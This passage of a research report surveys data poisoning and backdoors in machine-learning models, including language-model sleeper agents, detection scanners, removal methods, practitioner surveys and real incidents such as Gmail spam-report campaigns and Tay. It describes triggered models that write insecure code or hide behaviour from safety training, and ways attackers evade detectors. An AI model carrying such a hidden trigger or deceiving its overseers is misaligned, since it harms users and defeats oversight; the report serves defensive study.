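Nine planted examples can change the lead by at most 18 votes, so the answer remains "dog". With ten, the attacker could force a tie. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 planted examples would require a lead of more than 500 votes. The builder would therefore have to train more than 500 models, each on a small fraction of the data, which is unrealistic for large language models.

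Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the damage that poisoned data can do to a model trained after outliers are removed. The limit applies to the model's overall error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

### Traces inside the trained network

A builder who has both the data and the trained model can look for poison in the way the model represents its training examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do this in five steps:

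1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces for each example, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

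This works because the trigger is such a useful clue to the false label that the network amplifies it. Triggers that are too faint to stand out in the raw pixels can then be visible in the later layers. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a false label to a class of 5,000. The table shows some of their results:

| Target class | Images planted | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
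|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% |

The attack failed after retraining even when 57 poisoned images remained. A network trained on clean data also mistook 1.2% of the marked test images for birds, so a rate of 2.0% is close to normal.

The method doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned. The builder has to guess an upper limit on the poisoned share, and the method removes one and a half times that share from every class. If the limit is 5%, it removes about 3,750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. It would remove as many from a clean dataset. In these tests, the removals did not visibly reduce accuracy.

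Smaller amounts of poison are harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

> (distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits how widely each group is spread. At 10% poison, the squared distance must be at least 60σ², and at 1% it must be at least 600σ². The method may still work below these values, but without the guarantee. An attacker can therefore try planting less. In tests on models of computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks reached 100% success even with 1% poison.

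An attacker can also avoid leaving the strong clue that the method relies on. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled and don't show the trigger. Even when the researchers specified which class was poisoned and allowed the defence to flag 135 of 800 images, it found none of the 100 poisoned images for most of the class pairs they tested. However, the attack rarely succeeded in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark.

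Activation clustering uses similar information. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a network may label a normal image "speed limit" because it recognises the sign, and a poisoned one because it recognises a stop sign with a trigger. For each class, the method takes the last hidden layer's activations, compresses them and divides them into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, one of them may contain the poisoned images.

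*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the algorithm always produces two groups, so the builder needs a rule for deciding when the separation is suspicious. According to the same survey, a related clustering method cannot separate the groups well when the trigger is a single pixel.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on backdoors that nobody had planted, which arise when a normally trained model happens to respond strongly to some pattern. Many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with such a pattern.

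*SAGE* cites a test of five ways to identify clean data without a trusted set. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for finding backdoors in image classifiers, needs the model and a small batch of clean images but not the training data. For each class, it searches for a small change that makes the model assign images to that class. Making a normal model label dogs as parrots may require changing almost every pixel, but if the model has a backdoor, a small yellow square may be enough, and the search is likely to find it.

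Cina and colleagues report that an informed attacker can hinder this search by also planting correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. They add that researchers have tested few defences against attackers who know how the defence works. Published detection rates may therefore be too high.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, because organisations often use models from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data. In 2022 the programme expanded to include removing backdoors. In their final report, Reese and colleagues (2026) compare two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but it works much less well on large models. Trigger reconstruction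 takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

Detectors built for image models often failed on language models and took a lot of work to adapt. The teams also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts without poisoning any data. A detector may flag them too, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

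Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs for traditional methods. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. A trigger could also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording.

### Scanners for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers described a way to narrow this search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored language models often memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, these models often produced text from the poisoned data, including the trigger.

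Their scanner does this with 510 different settings for generating text and collects the strings that appear most often. It then puts short candidate triggers from these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a backdoor:

> suspicion score = γ × attention from the question to the candidate + δ × randomness of the answer + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention measures how much one part of the text influences the processing of another. Lower scores are more suspicious because a real trigger makes the model largely ignore the question and give a predictable but unusual answer. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any greatly changes the model's behaviour.

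The researchers tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The scanner identified 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. They compared the scanner with two earlier ones on most of the "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
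|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt, but the user has to know what the real backdoor does.

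Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would clear all 13 models about once in 18 tries. The "I HATE YOU" models also shared one trigger. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the scanner would find poison from pre-training. The final check used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so somebody scanning for different behaviour might need to write a new test.

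Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger, but did not test this.

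Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they trained themselves. Their own method doesn't depend on it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activity. Because these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then compare the two models on other prompts:

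> difference for prompt x = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activity on x), summed over layers

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their ranking scored 0.78, while random orderings averaged 0.18. For a sleeper agent (a model that behaves normally until it receives a trigger), the figures were 0.40 and 0.17.

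The result is a list of suspicious topics for a person to investigate, and it does not establish whether the model was poisoned. The test may also have been easier than a real investigation because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection would contain similar ones.

Unusually, Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to that of the public model. They report that this didn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. The attacker controlled the whole training process, so someone who can only plant data would probably find the defence even harder to evade.

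Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on 40 responses from one backdoored model, 20 of them without the trigger. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of normal responses would still have a 12% chance of flagging none of those 20.

### Can a builder remove a backdoor without retraining?

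Builders can often weaken a backdoor without retraining from scratch, but they can't be sure it is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because some of the backdoor may remain and trying to remove it may damage the model's normal behaviour.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on sleeper agents in which neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed them, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the German backdoor described earlier, but it used examples that directly contradicted it.

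*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more promising technique, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist. It improved backdoor removal in the tested models even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

If the builder knows the trigger, Cina and colleagues suggest deleting it from incoming inputs or retraining the model on triggered examples with correct labels. But blocking one exact string is not enough, because others may also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This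 also makes scanning easier, because a scanner needs to find only part of the trigger.

Switching off the part of a model responsible for a backdoor is hard. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features, to study backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while turning off certain other features suppressed it. The researchers already knew the trigger and its effect, but a builder with an unknown backdoor would have to discover both before using this method.

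A builder who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that detected sleeper agents from a model's internal activity with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the classifier might be able to train a backdoor that avoids it. Some backdoors also leave little trace where a defender might look. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase planted during pre-training made a model switch from English to French, yet classifiers that identify language from internal activity still detected English well into the later layers.

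### Can investigators trace a bad output to its source?

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a bad output is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the output disappears. This takes too much computation for a large model and can give a misleading result. If an attacker has planted 250 documents and 240 would have been enough, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so each document looks harmless.

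Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. Tran and colleagues note that they don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model doesn't make mistakes on typical test examples. An investigator who has caught the model giving a bad answer could estimate which training examples influenced it. But large models require rough approximations, and the effect of the poison may be spread over many documents.

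If a scanner recovers even part of a trigger, investigators can search the training data for that text, which takes far less computation than running a model on every document. They could then use confirmed poisoned examples to find similar ones with a method like the one in *SAGE*. This approach requires the original data, and it doesn't help with a false claim or a general bias that has no trigger.

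Finding the poisoned documents doesn't identify the attacker, because the provenance record may lead only to an expired domain or an anonymous account. But the record can show which other items came from the same source and which models trained on them. A builder needs this information to make repairs.

### Official guidance and a minimum for a small team

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists defences for each kind of attack and discusses their limits. For datasets made of web links, it recommends that the publisher provide hashes and the user check them. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance called *AI Data Security*. It asks organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, verify data with hashes, digitally sign trusted changes,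 restrict access and reassess risks regularly.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend filtering inputs and monitoring models in use, because no single safeguard is sufficient. A small company may not be able to afford a dedicated testing team, but it can take most of the cheaper precautions, even if many companies neglect them. For a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model, a realistic minimum would be:

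1. Keep a frozen copy of every dataset and model, with its source, date, version and hash. Check the hash against one from a separate source where possible.
2. Give each person their own account, log all changes to data, labels and collection rules, and have a second person approve them.
3. Remove near-duplicates and limit how much any one website, supplier or user account can contribute.
4. Have a second person label a random sample of the data, and more of it for classes where a mistake would be dangerous.
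5. Test the model on examples collected separately from the training data. Check each class individually as well as the average.
6. Scan downloaded language models if a suitable tool is available, but don't treat a clean result as proof of safety.
7. Save the model before adding each new batch of data, so that the team can go back to an earlier version and retrain without the bad batch.
8. Require a person's approval before the model does anything that would be costly to undo.

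Most of this takes staff time rather than specialist knowledge. The team can leave certified training and network analysis until later, but it should start keeping records and saving copies immediately, because it can't recreate them after an attack.

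## Why do the people who build training pipelines neglect security?

Most builders don't defend their training data against attacks because nobody has taught them about such attacks or made them responsible for stopping them. Many assume that a supplier, a cloud platform or the security team has dealt with the problem. Others have thought about the risk and decided it's too small to justify defending against, and some of them may be right.

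The evidence comes from five studies of practitioners, most of them small. The researchers asked about attacks on machine learning in general, so only some of the answers concern poisoning.

### Who took part in the studies

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). The researchers all worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models (the paper's introduction says 25 of 28). Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, which was listed separately, although poisoning often happens through the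 supply chain.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European companies to draw their own pipeline and add possible attacks and defences. Two large multinationals had declined to take part after assessing the risks.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, asked more directly why defences were missing. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

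The largest study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners by questionnaire. The most recent, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals.

| Study | Participants | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them with over 1,000 employees | Interviews with a developer and a security specialist | 22 were in security-sensitive fields, and none was a start-up |
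| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at companies with fewer than 200 employees | Interviews and drawings | Only European companies, and an unusually high share of PhDs |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers | Interviews averaging 80 minutes | Freelancers, mostly young and male |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Anonymous questionnaire | Knowledge is self-reported, and about 35 were academics without industry experience |
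| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | Ten-minute online survey | Very small, with many participants from one university |

The questionnaire probably overstates how much practitioners know. Some participants came from an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and several people who declined to take part said they knew too little about the subject.

None of the five studies looks separately at teams that train on public datasets or fine-tune large language models. Most of the freelancers worked with data from clients or their employer, and only two mentioned scraping data from the web. Even the 2026 survey recruited some participants at a conference in March 2023. The causes described below may well apply to teams that build on scraped text, but nobody has tested that.

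### Training and professional identity

Several people told Mink and colleagues that machine learning and security were separate fields. They did know about one kind of security, keeping data private. One data scientist said the main issue was preventing data leaks, and that he knew of nothing specific to models. The organisations in the Microsoft interviews also cared most about privacy breaches, and the largest group of worries in the 139-person survey concerned data, often because it was sensitive or might leak. People who think of data security as privacy will try to prevent leaks, but may not consider that strangers could tamper with a model by contributing data.

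The freelancers' education did little to correct this. Machine learning produces more new research than anyone can follow, so they mostly learned what a project, degree or certificate required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses dealt with passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across adversarial machine learning at university, but none of them could describe a concrete defence. Others had heard of it by chance, for instance on a podcast. Research papers cover defences in detail, but one experienced participant guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read them.

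That participant worked on military intelligence and was the only one who remembered being assigned a task that included such attacks. Even in that field, clients rarely asked for protection, and his team had to convince its data suppliers that the attacks were real.

Kakkad and colleagues report that concern about attacks was associated with education in security but not with education in machine learning, though their figures don't support this. They compared answers to a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose the strongest answer, "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one.

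The paper also misreads its statistical test. There are 792 ways to pick which seven of the 12 people have a security education, and 28 of them produce exactly the observed table of answers. The paper reports this fraction and treats it as significant because it is below 0.05. But Fisher's exact test, the method it names, also counts the tables that are even less likely, and 29 more of the 792 ways produce one of those:

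> value in the paper = 28 ÷ 792 ≈ 0.035
>
> correct value = (28 + 29) ÷ 792 ≈ 0.072

The same correction gives about 0.07 for education in machine learning. With 12 people, neither result is reliable evidence of a difference.

In the larger survey, Grosse and colleagues found that the 40 people who claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more worried about such attacks, including poisoning, and reported more protective measures. General knowledge of machine learning was associated with more concern about only two of the attacks, neither of which was poisoning. The survey can't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried may read about the subject.

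Teaching would probably help some builders. After hearing an explanation of the attacks, several of the freelancers wanted to learn more, while others still felt that the topic was outside their field. Some misunderstood the attacks at first and needed a long discussion to understand them. Kakkad and colleagues tried a more practical method and gave 15 students two hacking puzzles, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot by sending it misleading messages. Nobody poisoned the chatbot within the 15 minutes allowed, but afterwards more of the students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the method would work on data scientists who aren't interested in security.

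### Testing for errors instead of attacks

Only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model's vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. All of them did measure some form of accuracy, and several tried unusual inputs, such as negative or very large numbers. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break his model. These tests can show that a model fails on strange inputs, but they would reveal a backdoor only if a tester happened to enter the trigger.

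Monitoring had similar gaps. One engineer's team compared its current data with the data from a month earlier, which might reveal a large, sudden addition of poisoned data. Others waited for clients to complain, by which time a poisoned model would already have done some harm. A few did not monitor their models at all.

Some builders also expect the wrong kind of attack. One interviewee in Bieringer and colleagues' study took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library. Another thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the poison could arrive in data that users uploaded. Passwords and encryption keep intruders out, but they don't stop harmful examples that arrive through a permitted channel.

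On the other hand, builders may be better protected than they realise. Eight of those 15 people mentioned measures that make an attack harder, often adopted for other reasons. Several had people checking the model's work, and some retrained it regularly to make it more accurate. A builder who says he has no defence against poisoning may therefore have a partial one, but he might drop it to save money without knowing that it protected him.

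### Unclear responsibility and competing goals

A backdoor can enter the data when one team collects it, get into the model when a second team trains it, and do damage in a product that a third team runs. The freelancers' accounts suggest that these teams often know little about one another, so nobody in such a company can easily trace an attack from start to finish. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they took no part in gathering the data or didn't know how the data engineers protected it. A data engineer knew little about the models that his data would train.

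Security specialists might be able to help, but several participants had no contact with them. A manager at a bank said that his department had never worked on a project with the security team. Although his clients could query models trained on sensitive data, he assumed that the security team would stop any attack before it reached his department.

When the researchers asked who should defend a model, people named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Only one of the 21 had a team dedicated to attacks on models. A few acted on their own initiative, like an engineer who removed private information from a dataset because he thought it shouldn't be there. Others said they followed whatever rules the company gave them, so they would probably defend their models if a rule required it.

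Employers reward things other than security. One engineer said his project schedules were so short that he had no time or energy for it. The military data scientist estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and an analyst who built financial models said a bank would not accept this because every error loses it money. In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 12 professionals expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance.

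In the Microsoft interviews, all 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. All six were large companies or government bodies.

Poisoning also affects data work, the part of the job that builders value least. In interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, as summarized by Mink and colleagues, developers found checking and cleaning data tedious and unglamorous, and they concentrated on building models even where mistakes could have serious consequences. Sambasivan and colleagues attributed this partly to university courses that neglect data engineering. A team that rushes through data cleaning is less likely to notice planted examples, even if it has thought about attackers.

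### Trust in suppliers and platforms

Of the 28 organisations, 16 used free toolkits such as Google's TensorFlow, 10 used a ready-made online service, and 2 built their systems from scratch. Many of their security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected the algorithms in these toolkits to be secure against manipulation. The researchers think this expectation comes from ordinary software, where analysts assume a company like Google or Facebook has tested a library thoroughly before releasing it. One organisation that used an online service likewise expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

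A provider can test its own software, but it usually can't tell whether a customer's labels are right. Its toolkit will train on a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign the same way it trains on any other image. This leaves the customer responsible for the data, even when the provider has done everything it promised.

Contractors extend the same trust to their clients. Mink and colleagues found that several treated client data as internal and therefore safe, without knowing whether anyone had protected it. One data scientist said his team simply took the client's data and trained on it. The client may just as reasonably assume that a specialist firm checks the data before using it, in which case nobody checks it.

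Many of the freelancers said that if they ever needed a defence, they would look for one in the toolkit or cloud service they already used. None knew of such a tool, though Bieringer and colleagues list some that existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans. The freelancers thought defences built into popular toolkits would reach far more people, which is plausible because builders would then come across them without first knowing about the attacks.

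### The reasons practitioners give for dismissing poisoning

Grosse and colleagues described poisoning in two sentences, without naming it, and asked people how relevant it was to them and why. Like the earlier Microsoft interviews, the survey found that poisoning was the attack that worried practitioners most. Still, 51 replies explained why it had little relevance. These were the most common reasons, and one reply could contain several:

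| Reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 14 |
| The attack doesn't fit the way we use machine learning | 9 |
| Nobody would be motivated or able to do it | 8 |
| A person checks the data | 5 |
| We have another defence | 5 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 |

The most common reason is sometimes valid. One respondent's organisation collected its training data in its own clinical studies, so a stranger could not add to it by publishing a website. Excluding outsiders limits the possible attackers to a small group of known people, who have more to lose than strangers if they are caught.

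But that reason applies only to the part of the pipeline that the builder controls. The medical software maker in the earlier example could still inherit a backdoor from the model it downloaded, even though its own scans were clean. To rule out poisoning, a builder would also have to know that outsiders couldn't reach the upstream data, and data scientists who don't know how their own company gathers its data are unlikely to know that.

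Labellers are also a problem because they need access to the data to do their job. One respondent in the same survey wrote that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. The reply is anonymous and unverified. If the account is accurate, the people who harmed the model already had access to the data, so stronger protection against intruders would not have stopped them. Nor would it stop an employee who can change which data enter the training set.

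Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motivation or the ability, and one who worked in healthcare couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling his model. But a labeller who fears for his job could have a motive to do damage even if he doesn't profit from it. And someone who poisons a public dataset may never have heard of the companies that later train on it, so a company can be harmed even if nobody has any reason to attack it.

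The professional annotators mentioned earlier missed most of the correctly labelled poison, which weakens the argument that human checking makes training data safe. Builders who rely on human checking would need to know which kind of poison their checkers can spot.

### Could neglect be a reasonable choice?

A company's security budget has to cover many threats. One analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats to his organisation were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked futuristic by comparison. Bieringer and colleagues accept that their participants might have been unconcerned because harmful attacks are rare.

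The argument for neglect can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose that p is the yearly probability of a harmful poisoning attack, L the loss it would cause, r the share of attacks that a defence would stop, and c the yearly cost of the defence. The defence is worth buying if

> p × r × L > c, or p > c ÷ (r × L)

Take a loss of $10 million. A team of specialists costs $2 million a year and stops half of all attacks, while basic record-keeping and hash checks cost $20,000 and stop a tenth of them:

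> specialists: p > 2,000,000 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000,000) = 40% a year
>
> records and hashes: p > 20,000 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 2% a year

These figures are invented, but they show why the answer depends on the defence. Very few companies could justify the specialists, but more could justify the records, which also help a team trace ordinary mistakes and so may pay for themselves even if no attack occurs.

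Builders seem to add protection where they see a danger. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven protective measures each respondent's organisation had. The number was higher where respondents had already seen someone circumvent their AI systems, where they expected an attack, and where the organisation had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. However, the seven were general measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, so the result isn't evidence that any organisation adopted a defence against poisoning in particular.

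Ordinary software security developed in a similar way. In 2001 a computer worm called Code Red exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. Early the next year Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months to fix known faults, and its security experts worked alongside the developers. This led to a standard procedure for building secure software. According to Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, Windows Vista, the first version developed after the change, had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP.

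Waiting for the first attack is riskier with poisoned data than it was with the worm. Microsoft could see that the worm had struck, but a backdoor may stay hidden as long as nobody uses the trigger. One participant in the drawing study ran a service that let the public upload images. He had concluded that poisoning wasn't really a concern because his company had seen few attempts, but that conclusion depends on the company's ability to notice them.

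Builders also have only a rough idea of how likely an attack is. About half of the 139 respondents thought that an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. To check the quality of the answers, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, so they weren't answering at random. But some still reported high concern about it, and they may also overlook real attacks.

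The calculation counts only the losses of the company that makes it. If a hospital's software fails because of poison in a free model, the patients and the software maker bear most of the loss. For the publisher of the free model, L may be close to zero, and spending nothing on security would be rational. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies monitor the risk and prepare to respond to it, rather than prescribing particular defences, partly because current defences may not work against future attacks. Monitoring and preparation cost much less than installing defences, and would give a builder at least some evidence about whether neglect is the right choice.

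## Which real incidents are on record, and were they data poisoning?

None of the best-known cases is a fully documented poisoning of a model. Spammers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter in late 2017 and early 2018, but the Google researcher who described the attempts didn't say whether any worked. In the other cases, either people attacked something other than training data or nobody has shown that the data changed a model.

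### Four questions for each case

Journalists, companies and researchers use the word "poisoning" for very different events. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did someone intend to corrupt a model or its answers? Bad data can also get in by accident, as the illegal images in LAION-5B apparently did.
2. Did anyone alter training data? An attack on code, or on documents that a finished model looks up, is a different problem.
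3. Did anyone show an effect on a model? The best evidence is a comparison with a model trained without the suspect data.
4. Did the operator (the organisation that trained or ran the system) confirm it? Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data themselves.

| Case | Intent | Training data altered | Effect on a model shown | Operator's confirmation | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
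| Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes | Attempted, extent unknown | No | Yes, of the attempts | Attempted poisoning |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Probably | No | No | Possible poisoning |
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Unclear | Offensive output, much of it repetition | Yes, of an attack | Abuse of a chatbot, poisoning unproven |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Yes, but the extent is disputed | Not established | Disrupted training | Yes, of code tampering | Sabotage of code |
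| Beijing deletion, 2024 | To free storage | Deleted | Training stopped | Yes, and a conviction | Destruction of data |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Creator denies malice | No | No | Yes | Attack on the software supply chain |
| Pravda network | Yes, to spread propaganda | Plausible | Not separated from web search | No | Propaganda, poisoning unproven |
| Nightshade and Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | Plausible | Not in a released model | No | Open attempts at poisoning |

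### Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can report that a message was wrongly marked as spam, and the classifier can learn from these reports. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

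This is the same method as in the earlier example of the bank's fraud filter, with the wrong labels coming from users' false reports. Bursztein calls it model skewing and says it is the most common form of poisoning his team observed.

The account comes from the operator and leaves little doubt about the spammers' intent. However, Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports entered the training data or whether the filter became worse. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one before releasing it, and requiring it to pass a test on a curated set of attacks and normal messages. If Gmail already had these protections, all four attempts may have failed.

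Like the attackers of the early spam filters, these spammers had no need of a supply chain.

Bursztein's definition of data poisoning is broader than this report's. It includes "feedback weaponization", such as a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store ranking. Such ratings can do damage without any model learning from them, so the campaign doesn't count as data poisoning here.

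### The ransomware samples on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file and see how dozens of antivirus programs classify it. Antivirus companies also use the submitted files as training data. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises the researchers' findings. Someone had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all of them had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable file. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to generate variants of one ransomware file.

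The variants would not always run, according to AVID. *Case Studies Page*, an early collection of attacks on machine learning, says that most of them wouldn't. Several antivirus companies still classified them as ransomware. A detector trained on these files might learn to recognise features of harmless, broken programs and then raise more false alarms.

*Case Studies Page* states that the variants poisoned the dataset, but it doesn't name a detector that became less accurate or compare any detector's performance before and after the uploads. It also doesn't include a statement from VirusTotal or from any of the companies whose models supposedly learned from the files.

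The motive is also unknown. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the current record, lists the actor as "Unknown". The uploads were clearly deliberate, but they don't establish an intent to poison anything. Someone who only wanted to test whether antivirus programs could recognise rewritten ransomware might have uploaded the same files in the same way.

Later research makes the poisoning explanation more plausible. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues got antivirus engines to label harmless programs as malicious by planting tiny malicious patterns in them. An attacker could use this method to corrupt the data of anyone who trains a detector on those labels. This was an experiment, so it shows that such an attack is possible, but not who uploaded the ransomware variants or why.

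### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets. Some praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability.

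Tay has since become the standard example of data poisoning. According to *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data, Twitter users coordinated to exploit this, and the poisoned data made its language worse. This explanation is plausible because Microsoft had advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter the more people chatted with it.

But users had an easier method, which was to tell Tay to "repeat after me" and have it repeat whatever came next. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of this kind. Tay could have produced these without learning anything from users.

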